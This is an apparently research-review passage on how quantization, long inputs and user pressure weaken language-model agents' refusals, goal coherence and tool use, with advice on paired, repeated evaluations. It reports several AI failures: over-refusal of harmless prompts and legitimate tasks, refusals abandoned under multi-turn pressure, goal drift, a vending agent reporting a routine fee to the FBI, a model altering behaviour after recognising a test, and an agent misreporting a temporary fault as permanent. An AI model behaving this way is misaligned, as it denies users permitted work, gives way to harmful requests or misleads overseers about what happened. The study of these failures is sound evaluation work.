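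At very low precision, a model can become less able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. With its cache at 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85% of a set of harmless prompts, up from 2%, and lost 55% of its refusals of harmful ones. A developer who looked only at the overall refusal rate could mistake the extra refusals for caution.

### Compliance and broken replies

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found another case in which the rounding method changed whether a rounded copy complied with more or fewer unsafe requests than the original. The original Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% of 300 unsafe requests. A plain 4-bit copy complied with 19.0%, a 4-bit AWQ copy with 11.0% and an 8-bit copy with 13.3%.

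These differences are small for a sample of this size. The plain 4-bit copy complied with 13 more requests than the original. That is a difference of 4.3 points, with a standard error of about 3 if the two sets of replies are independent. Kaya's estimate of +3.8 points for a 4-bit copy of another version of Qwen3-4B makes a small real increase more plausible. On requests that called for deception, compliance rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

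The smaller Qwen3-1.7B showed a much larger rise, from 56.7% to 77.6% at 4 bits. But rounding had also damaged its ability to write. Agnihotri and colleagues classified 42% of its replies as incoherent for repeating the same phrases, up from 3% before rounding. A judge model may label such a reply as compliance because it contains no refusal, even if it is useless to the person who asked. The 4-bit copy also solved only 9% of programming problems, down from 41%, while its scores on several multiple-choice tests changed by only a few points.

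In the single-reply tests, refusals of plainly harmful requests were not always among the last things to fail. They held up in some models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with a 3-bit cache, but in others a substantial number failed while perplexity or text similarity barely changed. None of these studies tested the same perturbed copies on multi-step tool use, so they cannot establish whether refusal or tool use fails first.

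### Refusing again and again

Refusal persistence is the probability that a model that has refused a harmful request will keep refusing as the interaction continues. The power formula fits this case fairly well because the user keeps any harmful answer even if the model later refuses again.

Suppose a user keeps pressing for something harmful, and the original model has a 2% chance of giving way at each turn. The chance that it is still refusing after 20 turns is 0.98^20, or 67%. If a perturbation raises the chance of giving way to 4% per turn, the chance of still refusing after 20 turns falls to 0.96^20, or 44%. A single-turn test would show a difference of 2 percentage points, while a 20-turn test would show 23.

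The effect is smaller if the chance of giving way varies between conversations. Suppose the original model never gives way in half of them and has a 4% chance per turn of giving way in the other half. If the perturbation doubles that chance to 8%, the average chance on the first turn still rises from 2% to 4%. The share of conversations in which the model refuses for all 20 turns falls from 72% to 59%, a loss of 13 points instead of the 23 lost when every conversation has the same chance.

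*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured how often refusals last in models as released. The benchmark places agents with tools in simulated workplaces, where some requests are legitimate and others violate a policy. A simulated user reacts to what the agent says, and an average run lasts 14.7 turns. The benchmark counts an unsafe completion when the agent carries out or enables a prohibited action. The table covers five of the 13 models. Its second column is a share of all adversarial runs, and its third is a share of the runs in which the model initially refused.

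| Model | First refused | Later gave way | Unsafe within 1 turn | Within 4 turns | Within 8 turns | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 8% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74% | 10% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 27% | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36% | 47% | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20% | 60% | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |

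Claude Opus 4.6 later abandoned 8% of its refusals, and Mistral Large 3 abandoned 60%. The two models did not refuse the same set of requests, since Mistral initially refused in only 20% of runs. Its abandoned refusals therefore account for 12% of all adversarial runs. Most of its unsafe completions occurred in runs where it never refused.

The published figures for the strongest models are not quite consistent. Asif and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 went from refusal to unsafe completion in 6% of adversarial runs, but that only 4% of adversarial runs ended in unsafe completion. The second number should be at least as large as the first. The two may come from different sets of runs, so small differences between the best models deserve little weight, but this problem is too small to explain the gap between 8% and 60%.

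A model can also persist by refusing too much. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 17% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 10% for Llama-3.3-70B. A perturbation that made a model more cautious, as rounding did to Llama-3.2-3B, could improve its persistence while making it less useful.

Unsafe completions became more common with more turns for every model, but not at a constant rate. Mistral Large 3 failed in 18% of runs on the first turn. Of the runs that were still safe, about 7% failed per turn over the next three turns and about 5% per turn over the following four. As with success on long tasks, this apparent decline in the failure rate could arise because the runs most prone to failure drop out early.

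Repeated runs confirm that some cases are much riskier than others. GPT-4o failed on 23% of combinations of scenario and attack when it attempted each one once, and failed at least once on 51% when it attempted each one ten times. If every combination had the same 23% risk and the attempts were independent, the second figure would have been 93%. The example with two kinds of conversation is therefore more realistic than the one with a constant chance per turn, and multiplying a single average rate over many turns would exaggerate the loss of persistence.

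The user's reactions also affect the risk. When the simulated user could not see the agent's previous reply, unsafe completions fell from 22% to 11% for GPT-4o and from 4% to 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Because users can adapt their requests to the agent's replies, a single-reply refusal rate could underestimate the risk in a long conversation, even if a developer knew that rate exactly.

### Refusal in a long context

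A long run also fills the input with text, which can change whether the model refuses even if no user applies pressure. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four agents harmful and harmless tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens of filler. This shifts the input distribution without damaging the model.

Adding filler raised one model's refusal rate and lowered another's. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without filler and about 40% with 200,000 random tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but to half its original rate according to the results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high, and DeepSeek-V3.1's changed little until the input approached the longest the model can accept.

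Changes in ability make these refusal rates hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from about 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. An agent that can no longer complete any task may refuse less often without becoming more dangerous. Hadeliya and colleagues also suggest that some of the extra refusals are not caused by safety training. A model that fails to keep track of its instructions might decline because it cannot work out what to do.

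The timing of a refusal matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. In a small share of the refused tasks, the agent made at least one tool call before declining. The proportion of these late refusals grew with input length, especially for Grok 4 Fast. A score based only on whether the agent eventually refused would count these runs as safe, even if the agent had already gathered information or changed something.

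These experiments used filler, mostly random tokens, and did not test whether a model keeps refusing a user who persists. They show that input length can affect refusal separately from the number of requests. The KV-cache study found no consistent increase in lost refusals with as many as 8,192 tokens of filler, but its inputs were much shorter than those in these experiments.

### Quantized models under continued pressure

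None of the studies above tested whether a quantized copy keeps refusing over many turns. Kadadekar and Kaya tested single replies, and Asif and colleagues tested models as released. The closest evidence comes from 12 scripted conversations in the KV-cache study that each end in a harmful request. With 16-bit caches, Qwen2.5-7B refused 8 of the final requests and Mistral-7B refused 6. With 4-bit caches, Qwen no longer refused 6 of its 8, while Mistral still refused all 6.

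The results do not support the KV-cache study's interpretation that conversations amplify the damage. Qwen lost a smaller share of its refusals in these conversations (75%) than on the 520 single requests (90%). Mistral's result is also compatible with its 15% loss on single requests, because if each of six refusals independently had a 15% chance of being lost, all six would survive about 37% of the time.

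The scripts also supplied the assistant's earlier replies, all of them cooperative, so the model made only one decision per conversation and never had to repeat its own refusal. These studies did not measure whether rounding raises the chance that the model gives way at each turn, as in the example with 2% and 4%.

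## Plan coherence under low precision and distribution shift

Plan coherence is the degree to which an agent's later actions still serve its original goal and plan. An agent moving a company's customer records to a new database can fail at this in several ways. It makes a bad plan if it decides to delete the old records before checking the copies. It carries out a good plan badly if it copies one table twice and skips another. It loses the goal if it notices that the old database is slow and spends the rest of the run speeding it up. The final score would show only that the task failed, so researchers need other measurements to tell these failures apart.

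To estimate how much of a perturbed copy's lost performance comes from bad planning, researchers can give it a plan written by the original model and see how much it improves. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measure one kind of execution error, in which an agent's call breaks the interface's rules but clearly stands for a valid action. Their program can carry out that action instead of rejecting the call. If success then rises, the agent had chosen the right actions but expressed them wrongly. In a pilot with one model, *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) found that more structured tool descriptions reduced format errors, but other failures remained and the agent still completed no tasks.

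Measuring loss of the goal requires a task in which every action can be compared with the goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, use a stock-trading simulation in which making a profit and reducing emissions require different investments. They define goal drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) / total budget.

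An agent scores 0 if all its money is in the right stocks, 1 if all of it is in the wrong stocks, and 0.5 if it is split evenly between them.

### Reasoning loops at 2 bits

The most detailed evidence on perturbed weights comes from problems where the model writes a long solution without tools. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with 2-bit copies of each made with GPTQ, allowing up to 32,000 tokens per problem.

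Many of the copies' solutions never ended properly. In some, the copy got stuck in a loop before reaching an answer. In others, it reached an answer but kept checking or restating it until it ran out of tokens. On MATH-500, 90% of the smaller copy's solutions contained a loop and 93% hit the token limit, while accuracy fell from 92.4% to 17.2%. Across models and tests, accuracy fell most where loops increased most (correlation −0.85).

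When Alimaskina and colleagues raised the generation limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens on a set of expert-level science questions, the original Qwen3-32B became more accurate. The 2-bit copy's accuracy barely changed, but its solutions became much longer. On tests where rounding made the reasoning unstable without destroying it, the low-precision copies took over four times as long per problem as the originals, even though they generated each token faster.

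The sampling method also affected how often models looped. On MATH-500, the larger copy looped in 29% of solutions when it always picked the top token and in 18% when it sampled at random. The 4-bit Gemma agent that repeated one failed call nine times always picked the top token too.

These loops seem to be a problem of very low precision. In a 4-bit format that also rounds the values passed between layers, average accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.9% for the smaller model and from 86.2% to 85.3% for the larger one, but nearly every solution ended properly.

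### Does planning fail before execution?

Alimaskina and colleagues also tried two repairs. In one, the original model wrote a short plan for the 2-bit copy to follow. In the other, called loop rescue, a program checked for repeated phrases. If the copy had given an answer before the loop, the program accepted that answer. Otherwise, the original model solved the problem from the beginning.

| Model and test | Original | 2-bit copy | Copy with original's plan | Copy with loop rescue | Copy with both |
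|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 93.3% | 92.5% | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| 32B, WinoGrande | 88.5% | 77.5% | 78.1% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 93.0% | 65.0% | 80.6% | 73.2% | 87.2% |
| 32B, AIME 2026 | 70.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| 8B, GSM8K | 96.1% | 52.7% | 65.7% | 74.5% | 80.1% |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 92.4% | 17.2% | 26.4% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

The copies seem to have had more trouble carrying out a plan than making one. On MATH-500, the original model's plan restored 56% of the accuracy that the larger copy had lost, but only 12% for the smaller copy. It restored nothing on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. If bad plans had been the main problem, good ones should have restored most of the lost accuracy, so these results do not show that planning fails before execution.

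Even this conclusion is tentative, because the plan was only a short outline and the 2-bit copy still had to plan the details. The outline may also have contained some of the mathematics, in which case the improvement overstates the damage to planning. A fuller test would also give the 2-bit copy's plans to the original model, whose success would show that the plans were good enough.

Loop rescue produced some of the largest gains, but we can learn less about the copy from them because the original model often solved the problem. The smaller copy looped in nearly all its MATH-500 solutions, so the original probably accounts for much of the rise in its score to 74.2%.

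The number of steps a test requires does not explain how much performance fell on it. The larger copy lost under 3% of its successes on GSM8K, which requires several arithmetic steps. It lost 29% of its accuracy above chance on WinoGrande, a two-option test of common sense, although 98% of its solutions ended properly. A plan hardly helped on WinoGrande, perhaps because the mistakes were in single judgements.

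Rounding can affect planning more directly in systems that control robots. In some of these, a world model predicts the consequences of possible actions and a planner ranks the actions by those predictions. *Quantization for Action, Execution for Deployment* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a small error can change the robot's path by reversing the order of the top-ranked actions. Quantization and random noise with the same average prediction error led to different success rates. Restoring precision to the parts that had looked most sensitive made the predictions more accurate but lowered the success rate. As in the margin account, the outcome depended on whether an error changed the ranking, not just on its size.

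*Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* (2026) found that 4-bit weights harmed planning more in some systems than in others, and that better calibration brought performance close to the original level. These planners are not language models, so the results only suggest what might happen in a language agent.

### Goal drift and an agent's history

Menon and colleagues ran their trading simulation for 30 steps, with news and messages meant to push the agent away from its assigned goal. Of eight models, only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, drifted noticeably. The others were released in 2025, so the result may not apply to the newest agents.

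The other models then took over one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and continued it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning had stayed on course in their own runs but moved further from the goal in this one. Models that reason before they answer resisted drift better, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

The same model had a very low risk with a clean history and a high risk with a bad one, so a constant hazard cannot describe both situations. Planted wrong answers similarly reduced accuracy in the running-sum experiment. If an agent's own mistakes can create a bad history, a perturbation might do most of its harm by causing the first bad decision. However, this study did not perturb any weights, and a stronger model might never produce the kind of history that GPT-4o-mini did.

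Each model stayed on course in all ten of its clean runs, but ten runs are too few to rule out a small chance of drifting at each step. If that chance were 1%, 26% of 30-step runs would drift, yet a model would still have about a 5% chance of completing all ten without drifting. The runs are therefore only weak evidence that a model would stay on course for hundreds of steps.

Some of the measured drift looks more like poor execution than a lost goal. In another experiment, agents had to reduce emissions for a while and then return to making a profit. Most recognised the change and put new money into profitable stocks, but some did not sell the environmental stocks they already held. Unclear instructions can have a similar effect. In the takeover experiment, GPT-5-mini stuck to the goal consistently only when the prompt explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget, including its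 current stocks.

### Breakdowns in Vending-Bench

An agent can also stop pursuing its goal without any outside pressure. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day. They had to order goods, stock the machine and set prices. Each task is easy, and the best models usually made money. OpenAI's o3-mini increased its net worth in four of five runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three of five.

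The failed runs often began with a small misunderstanding. On the morning of a delivery date, an agent would assume the goods had arrived and get an error when it tried to stock them. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude instead declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. In another, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in plain text instead of making them, and made no valid call for about 1,300 messages.

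Recovery was rare but possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up in one run, but hundreds of messages later it reread a delivery email and started selling again. In the two-state model described earlier, these agents had a small chance of going off course and an even smaller chance of recovering.

The chance of going off course was probably not constant either, because the risk was concentrated around deliveries. A perturbed copy that misread delivery dates slightly more often could therefore do much worse over a simulated year, even if it handled ordinary days just as well.

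Backlund and Petersson argue that long inputs alone did not cause the breakdowns. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, and Claude kept selling for an average of 51 days after that memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. This low correlation is poor evidence against a link because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling long before its memory was full. Without that model, the correlation rises to 0.81. The higher figure does not prove that full memories caused the breakdowns, because a model that used fewer tokens per simulated day would have reached both points later.

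Current models do much better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version, scores the bank balance after a simulated year, and GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs. An early collapse in any of those runs is very unlikely, because a single run ending with $500 or less would have raised the standard error above $3,700.

A low balance on Vending-Bench no longer means that an agent lost track of its goal. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, so a perfectly coherent agent can still leave most of that unearned. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth after recognising the test. It suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were traps, placed small orders and missed out on wholesale prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and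 Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5. A quantized copy of a model could likewise lose money by negotiating badly while still keeping track of its plan.

### Keeping a commitment for 20 steps

Five runs per model are too few to measure how the risk changes over time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 trials of a much simpler test, based on the Stanford marshmallow experiment. At each of 20 steps, the agent can take one marshmallow and end the run, or wait. If it waits through all 20 steps, it gets two. All eight models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

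Agents gave in during 17.6% of all trials, and at the first opportunity in 6.2% of all trials. A constant hazard of about 1% per step would have produced the same total, but the actual hazard after the first step averaged about 0.7%.

This early spike does not prove that any one agent became more reliable as it waited. Bogdanov and colleagues combined results from different models and personas. At a given step, the odds of giving in were 8.65 times higher for an agent playing a child than for one playing an adult. The average hazard could therefore fall because the agents differed, as it could in Zhao's mixture of easy and hard tasks.

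The separate curves for each model are more informative. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, peaked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and peaked early then rose again late in the run for Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral. A mixture of constant hazards can only produce a falling average, so the late rise shows that the hazard itself changed over time for at least these last two models.

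The published timings are not fully consistent. Bogdanov and colleagues report a median of about 17 steps to failure among failed runs, but an average of 16.5 steps over all runs. Because 82% of runs lasted to the end, the average would have been higher if half of the failures had come that late.

Eating the marshmallow is not always a failure of coherence, since an agent told to play a child who craves sweets may be following its instructions. The test is also weak evidence of how steady an agent will be in other settings. GPT-4o-mini almost never gave in, but it was the model that drifted in the trading simulation. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. Because hazards differ this much between models, a single formula seems unlikely to work for all of them.

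### Interruptions and failed actions in MAGMA-Bench

The environment can also change while an agent is working. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that direct one to three simulated robots in tasks requiring 10 to 90 successful actions. Each task has a clean version and several altered ones, in which a robot may drop an object, the user may change the rules, or an urgent request may interrupt the work.

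For each kind of disturbance, Bernat and colleagues calculate

share kept = tasks completed in both versions / tasks completed in the clean version.

The share of its successes that an agent keeps under disturbances separates sensitivity to disturbances from general ability, but a high share can be misleading. Suppose one agent completes 70 of 100 tasks without disturbances and still completes 42 of those 70 with them, while another completes 20 and then 15 of those 20. The second agent keeps a larger share (75% instead of 60%), but its 20 tasks may have been the easiest. In the experiments, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B kept a larger share of its successes under interruptions than GPT-6.1 Sol did, although GPT-6.1 Sol completed more of the interrupted tasks.

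The share of successes an agent keeps under perturbation also reflects ordinary variation between runs. An agent with a 75% chance of completing each task would, on average, repeat only 75% of its successes in a second clean run. Without a second clean run for comparison, we cannot attribute the whole loss to the perturbation.

Disturbances affected the models differently. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 kept more of its successes when actions failed than when a user interrupted it. A robot that drops an object can often try again, but an interrupted agent has to remember its unfinished work while it does something else.

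Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B was especially bad at resuming interrupted jobs in tasks with several robots. It made assignment errors on only 2% of the calls that Bernat and colleagues could check, but it completed none of the 12 interrupted jobs it should have resumed. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 12 of 21. An agent can therefore choose acceptable actions nearly every time and still lose a goal. In tasks without disturbances, Qwen's success rate was 68% with one robot and 11% with several, while GPT-6.1 Sol's was about 74% in both cases.

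Qwen did worse on longer tasks. The table combines clean and altered tasks. The prediction assumes the same accuracy at every step, chosen to match the group with the shortest tasks.

| Actions required | Tasks completed | Predicted by constant step accuracy | Average share of subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 73% | 73% | 80% |
| 16–30 | 39% | 56% | 67% |
| 31–45 | 32% | 38% | 53% |
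| 46–65 | 30% | 24% | 53% |
| 66–90 | 22% | 14% | 37% |

Success fell faster than predicted at first and then more slowly. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this pattern, and the groups contain different mixtures of scenarios. The pattern did not hold for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose success did not decline steadily with length.

Keeping track of the task was a large part of the difficulty. When gpt-oss-20b could see only the last eight messages, its success rate on clean tasks fell from 5.7% to 1.0%. An accurate list of completed and remaining goals improved its performance, but notes written by another copy of the model made it worse. Bernat and colleagues did not test whether quantization makes it harder for the model to keep track.

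### Fragile because they are long, or because they are hard?

Models may seem fragile on long tasks only because they have not mastered them yet. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that robustness mostly follows performance on the task. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with 24 versions of each question that differed in wording, examples, random noise or sampling settings. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions.

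A model's average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure. On an easy test of whether film reviews are positive, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and answered 81% to 94% of the questions consistently. If their mistakes had been independent across versions, they would have answered only 33% to 54% consistently. Their mistakes were instead concentrated on a few difficult questions.

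If the same is true of agents, a perturbation should do little harm on long tasks that the original model has mastered. Some of the τ²-bench results fit this prediction. The Qwen-3.6 agents, which completed nearly all telecom tasks, barely changed at 4 bits, whereas the less successful Gemma-4-31B made many more wrong calls.

The 2-bit results fit it less well. The original Qwen3-32B scored nearly the same on PIQA, a two-option test about everyday physics (93.7%), and MATH-500 (93.0%). After rounding to 2 bits, it lost 13% of its above-chance accuracy on PIQA and 30% of its accuracy on MATH-500. MATH-500 needs longer solutions, but it also requires an exact answer, so length may not be the reason for the larger loss.

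Models with similar accuracy can differ in consistency even when their weights are not perturbed. Two versions of gpt-oss differed by one point in accuracy on a reading test, but the larger one answered 78% of the questions consistently and the smaller one 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also say that their conclusions may not extend to tool use. Their argument supports comparing tasks of similar difficulty, but it does not show that long tasks carry no extra risk.

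### New names, formats and protocols for the same tools

Changing an agent's tools without changing its task is a more direct test. Liu and colleagues rewrote the tools for 2,748 tasks in up to 32 ways. Every version allowed the same actions and led to the same results. Some versions only renamed the tools or reordered their arguments, while others split one action into several dependent calls.

The table shows the success rate of Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on a mixture of interfaces.

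| Interface | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 77% | 81% |
| Arguments in a different order | 78% | 82% |
| Longer tool names | 70% | 76% |
| All tools merged into one | 36% | 79% |
| Extra call to look up an identifier | 77% | 88% |
| Separate calls to open, fill in and commit each action | 28% | 62% |
| Calls to look up tools and arguments before use | 7% | 75% |

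More calls did not always make the task harder. Having to look up an identifier first did not hurt performance, while merging all the tools into one halved the success rate without adding any calls. After training, the model did almost as well when it had to look up each tool as it did with the original tools, so most of the earlier loss in that version came from the unfamiliar procedure rather than the extra steps. The version with separate calls to open, fill in and commit each action remained clearly harder, so length or the need to remember an unfinished action may still matter there.

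Short tests also do not reliably identify the difficult interfaces. Liu and colleagues found that models often follow a procedure in isolated calls but break it during longer tasks. When they ranked the interfaces by difficulty using a few dozen simple instructions, the ranking had a correlation of 0.57 with the full results, compared with 0.72 when they used 36 of the actual tasks.

Models that learned a fixed set of tools can also keep using a tool's old name after it changes. In an example from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a model trained on demonstrations kept calling a tool by its former name, while a model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes used the new one. MAGMA-Bench renames objects, robots and actions in both short and long tasks, but Bernat and colleagues combine the results for all the names, so their figures can't show whether renaming does more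 harm in longer tasks.

Rounding might make unfamiliar tools even harder to use, since in Khan and Tiwari's small model it flipped far more decisions on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. The interface experiments did not compare models with their quantized copies, so they cannot show whether changing the tools hurts a quantized agent more than the original.

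## How to design evaluations that detect the damage

A developer comparing an original model with its perturbed copy needs to check whether the perturbation changed the agent's behaviour and whether the change is harmful. A knowledge test and a single final score can miss both the change and the harm. The procedure below targets the kinds of damage found in experiments so far.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
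| Run the original against itself | Scores and decisions change a little even without a perturbation |
| Give both models the same tasks, prompts, software and scoring rules | Any other difference can look like damage |
| Run each task several times | One run of an agent is a noisy measurement |
| Use several lengths of the same task | Longer tasks usually differ in content as well as length |
| Record errors at each step by type | Retries can keep the final score flat |
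| Lower the number of failed calls allowed | Real deployments may forgive less than the benchmark |
| Test refusal directly, in single replies and over many turns | Other tests contain few harmful requests |

The developer should decide what counts as a failure before running anything. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence from the exact configuration in use. A rounded copy is a new configuration, and so is the same copy with a new prompt or tool.

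### Comparing the original with itself

Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. That difference can change a model's decision when two options are nearly tied. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland measured how often this happens. They gave two of Cloudflare's models the same 2,400 decisions, such as classifying a customer's request or choosing whether an agent should call a tool, and changed one thing at a time.

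| Change | Decisions flipped, 9B model | Decisions flipped, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the server | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Using another serving program at 16 bits | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Processing eight requests at once | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Using other code for one type of layer | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

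Rounding to 4 bits clearly changed more decisions than anything else. The effect of 8-bit rounding was sometimes hard to tell from noise. One 8-bit copy of the smaller model flipped 21 decisions, while restarting a 4-bit copy of that model flipped 20. A developer who runs the original in one program and the copy in another will also count the effect of switching programs as damage from rounding.

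One restart may not be enough to measure the noise. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started a 4-bit copy of the larger model three times, the three pairs of runs differed on 22, 22 and 4 decisions. Agents can be even noisier. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite an experiment by Patodiya in which reusing stored calculations for earlier text made repeated agent runs diverge 37% of the time at 16 bits and 83% at 4 bits. Without this reuse, the repeated runs were identical.

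On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit copy of the larger model got six fewer right than the original. But 1,000 answers had changed: 436 from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another. Changing only the serving program changed about 156 answers, so rounding probably caused most of the 1,000 changes. The two models belong to one family and ran on one type of machine, so other developers need to measure their own noise instead of using the 0.92% figure.

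Random token sampling also makes an agent's results vary. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, samples the original twice on every prompt and compares the copy with the average of the two. The expected difference between the two samples is zero, and the spread of the differences indicates how noisy the comparison is. On 40 hard mathematics and programming problems, the original's two samples both succeeded or both failed only 31 times, so a copy whose outcome differed from the original's on nine problems would not be evidence of damage.

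Kaplan also includes models whose losses earlier experiments have already measured, because a test that never finds damage would still pass a check that compares the original with itself. An agent evaluation could use a 2-bit copy in this way. If the test cannot detect that copy's losses, it is too weak to show that a 4-bit copy is undamaged.

A statistically insignificant difference does not show that two models are equivalent. The developer has to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and accept the copy only if the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the original model's run-to-run variance as the limit, which may be too lenient for a noisy agent. If the original's score varies by 6 points from run to run, a copy that is always 2 points worse will usually stay within that range, even though it completes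 two fewer tasks in every hundred.

### How the choice of tasks reversed a result

*Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 20 order-management tasks. Each copy first attempted every task normally. Hu then made one tool call fail in each task that copy had completed. To recover, the agent only had to repeat the same call.

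With one of the five prompts, the 8-bit Llama copy completed 19 tasks normally and the 4-bit copy completed 10. The comparison of how they handled tool failures then depended on which tasks Hu counted and how strictly:

| Tasks counted | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy's own completed tasks | Tolerant | 4-bit ahead by 17.5 points |
| The 9 tasks both copies completed | Tolerant | No difference |
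| All 20, with zero for a task not completed normally | Tolerant | 8-bit ahead by 28.3 points |
| All 20, with zero for a task not completed normally | Strict | 4-bit ahead by 15.0 points |

The 4-bit copy did better in the first row because its score covered only ten tasks, and it recovered in all of them. The 8-bit copy's score included nine or ten more tasks, some of which it failed. Both copies always recovered on the nine tasks they shared. Counting all 20 tasks restored the 8-bit copy's advantage in ordinary competence.

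Strict scoring reversed the result again because of the answer format. The prompt asked for a number, but the 8-bit copy submitted a calculation such as 200.0 * 0.5 in 30 of its 38 successful runs with a tool failure, compared with 3 of 20 for the 4-bit copy. The tolerant program worked out the calculation and accepted the answer, while the strict one rejected it.

These scores are all correct, but they measure different things. To find out whether rounding harms recovery itself, researchers should use tasks that both models can complete when no fault occurs. To choose a model for a product, they should count every task and read the agent's output with the same program the product will use.

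The prompt mattered as much as the scoring. On the same ten tasks, the 4-bit Qwen copy was 50 points ahead with one prompt and 35 points behind with another. In an exploratory test, a 3-bit Llama copy given one prompt recovered in none of 32 runs, and in 31 of them it reported the temporary fault as permanent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that the information given to an agent affected its score more than the choice of model did. A test should therefore use the instructions and information the agent will have in deployment.

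Hu's 20 tasks come from two similar templates, and the confidence interval for the 28.3-point advantage runs from 6.7 to 48.3. The study shows that these choices can reverse a result, but not how often they do.

### Pairing the results

Because both models attempt the same tasks, the developer can compare them task by task, which removes much of the noise from differences in task difficulty. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of McNemar's test, which ignores tasks that both models passed or both failed. Let b be the number of tasks only the original passed and c the number only the copy passed. If the copy is as accurate as the original, each of the b + c disagreements is equally likely to favor either model.

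For the 4-bit copy above, b is 436 and c is 430. A fair coin tossed 866 times would often give a split this even, so there is no evidence of a net loss. For the same format in the smaller model, b is 527 and c is 413. A series of 940 fair coin tosses would give a split at least that lopsided against the copy about once in 10,000 series.

Pairing makes a test much more sensitive. Kübler and colleagues give an example in which each model is right half the time and the two disagree on 10% of questions. Treating their scores as independent would make the standard error of the difference about 2.2 times too large. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that paired tests typically needed less than half as many questions as unpaired tests across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard.

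McNemar's test detects only net harm. A copy with 436 worse decisions and 430 better ones passes it, as would a copy with 4 worse and 3 better. The developer therefore also needs to count all the changed decisions and compare that total with the number that change between two runs of the original.

Agent evaluations need repeated runs as well as pairing. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks, in 12 configurations. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points within a configuration. Scores still varied when the model always picked the most likely token. One agent completed 34% of tasks per attempt on average, 53% at least once in five attempts and 16% in all five. The last two measures can reveal a copy that has become less consistent without becoming less successful on average.

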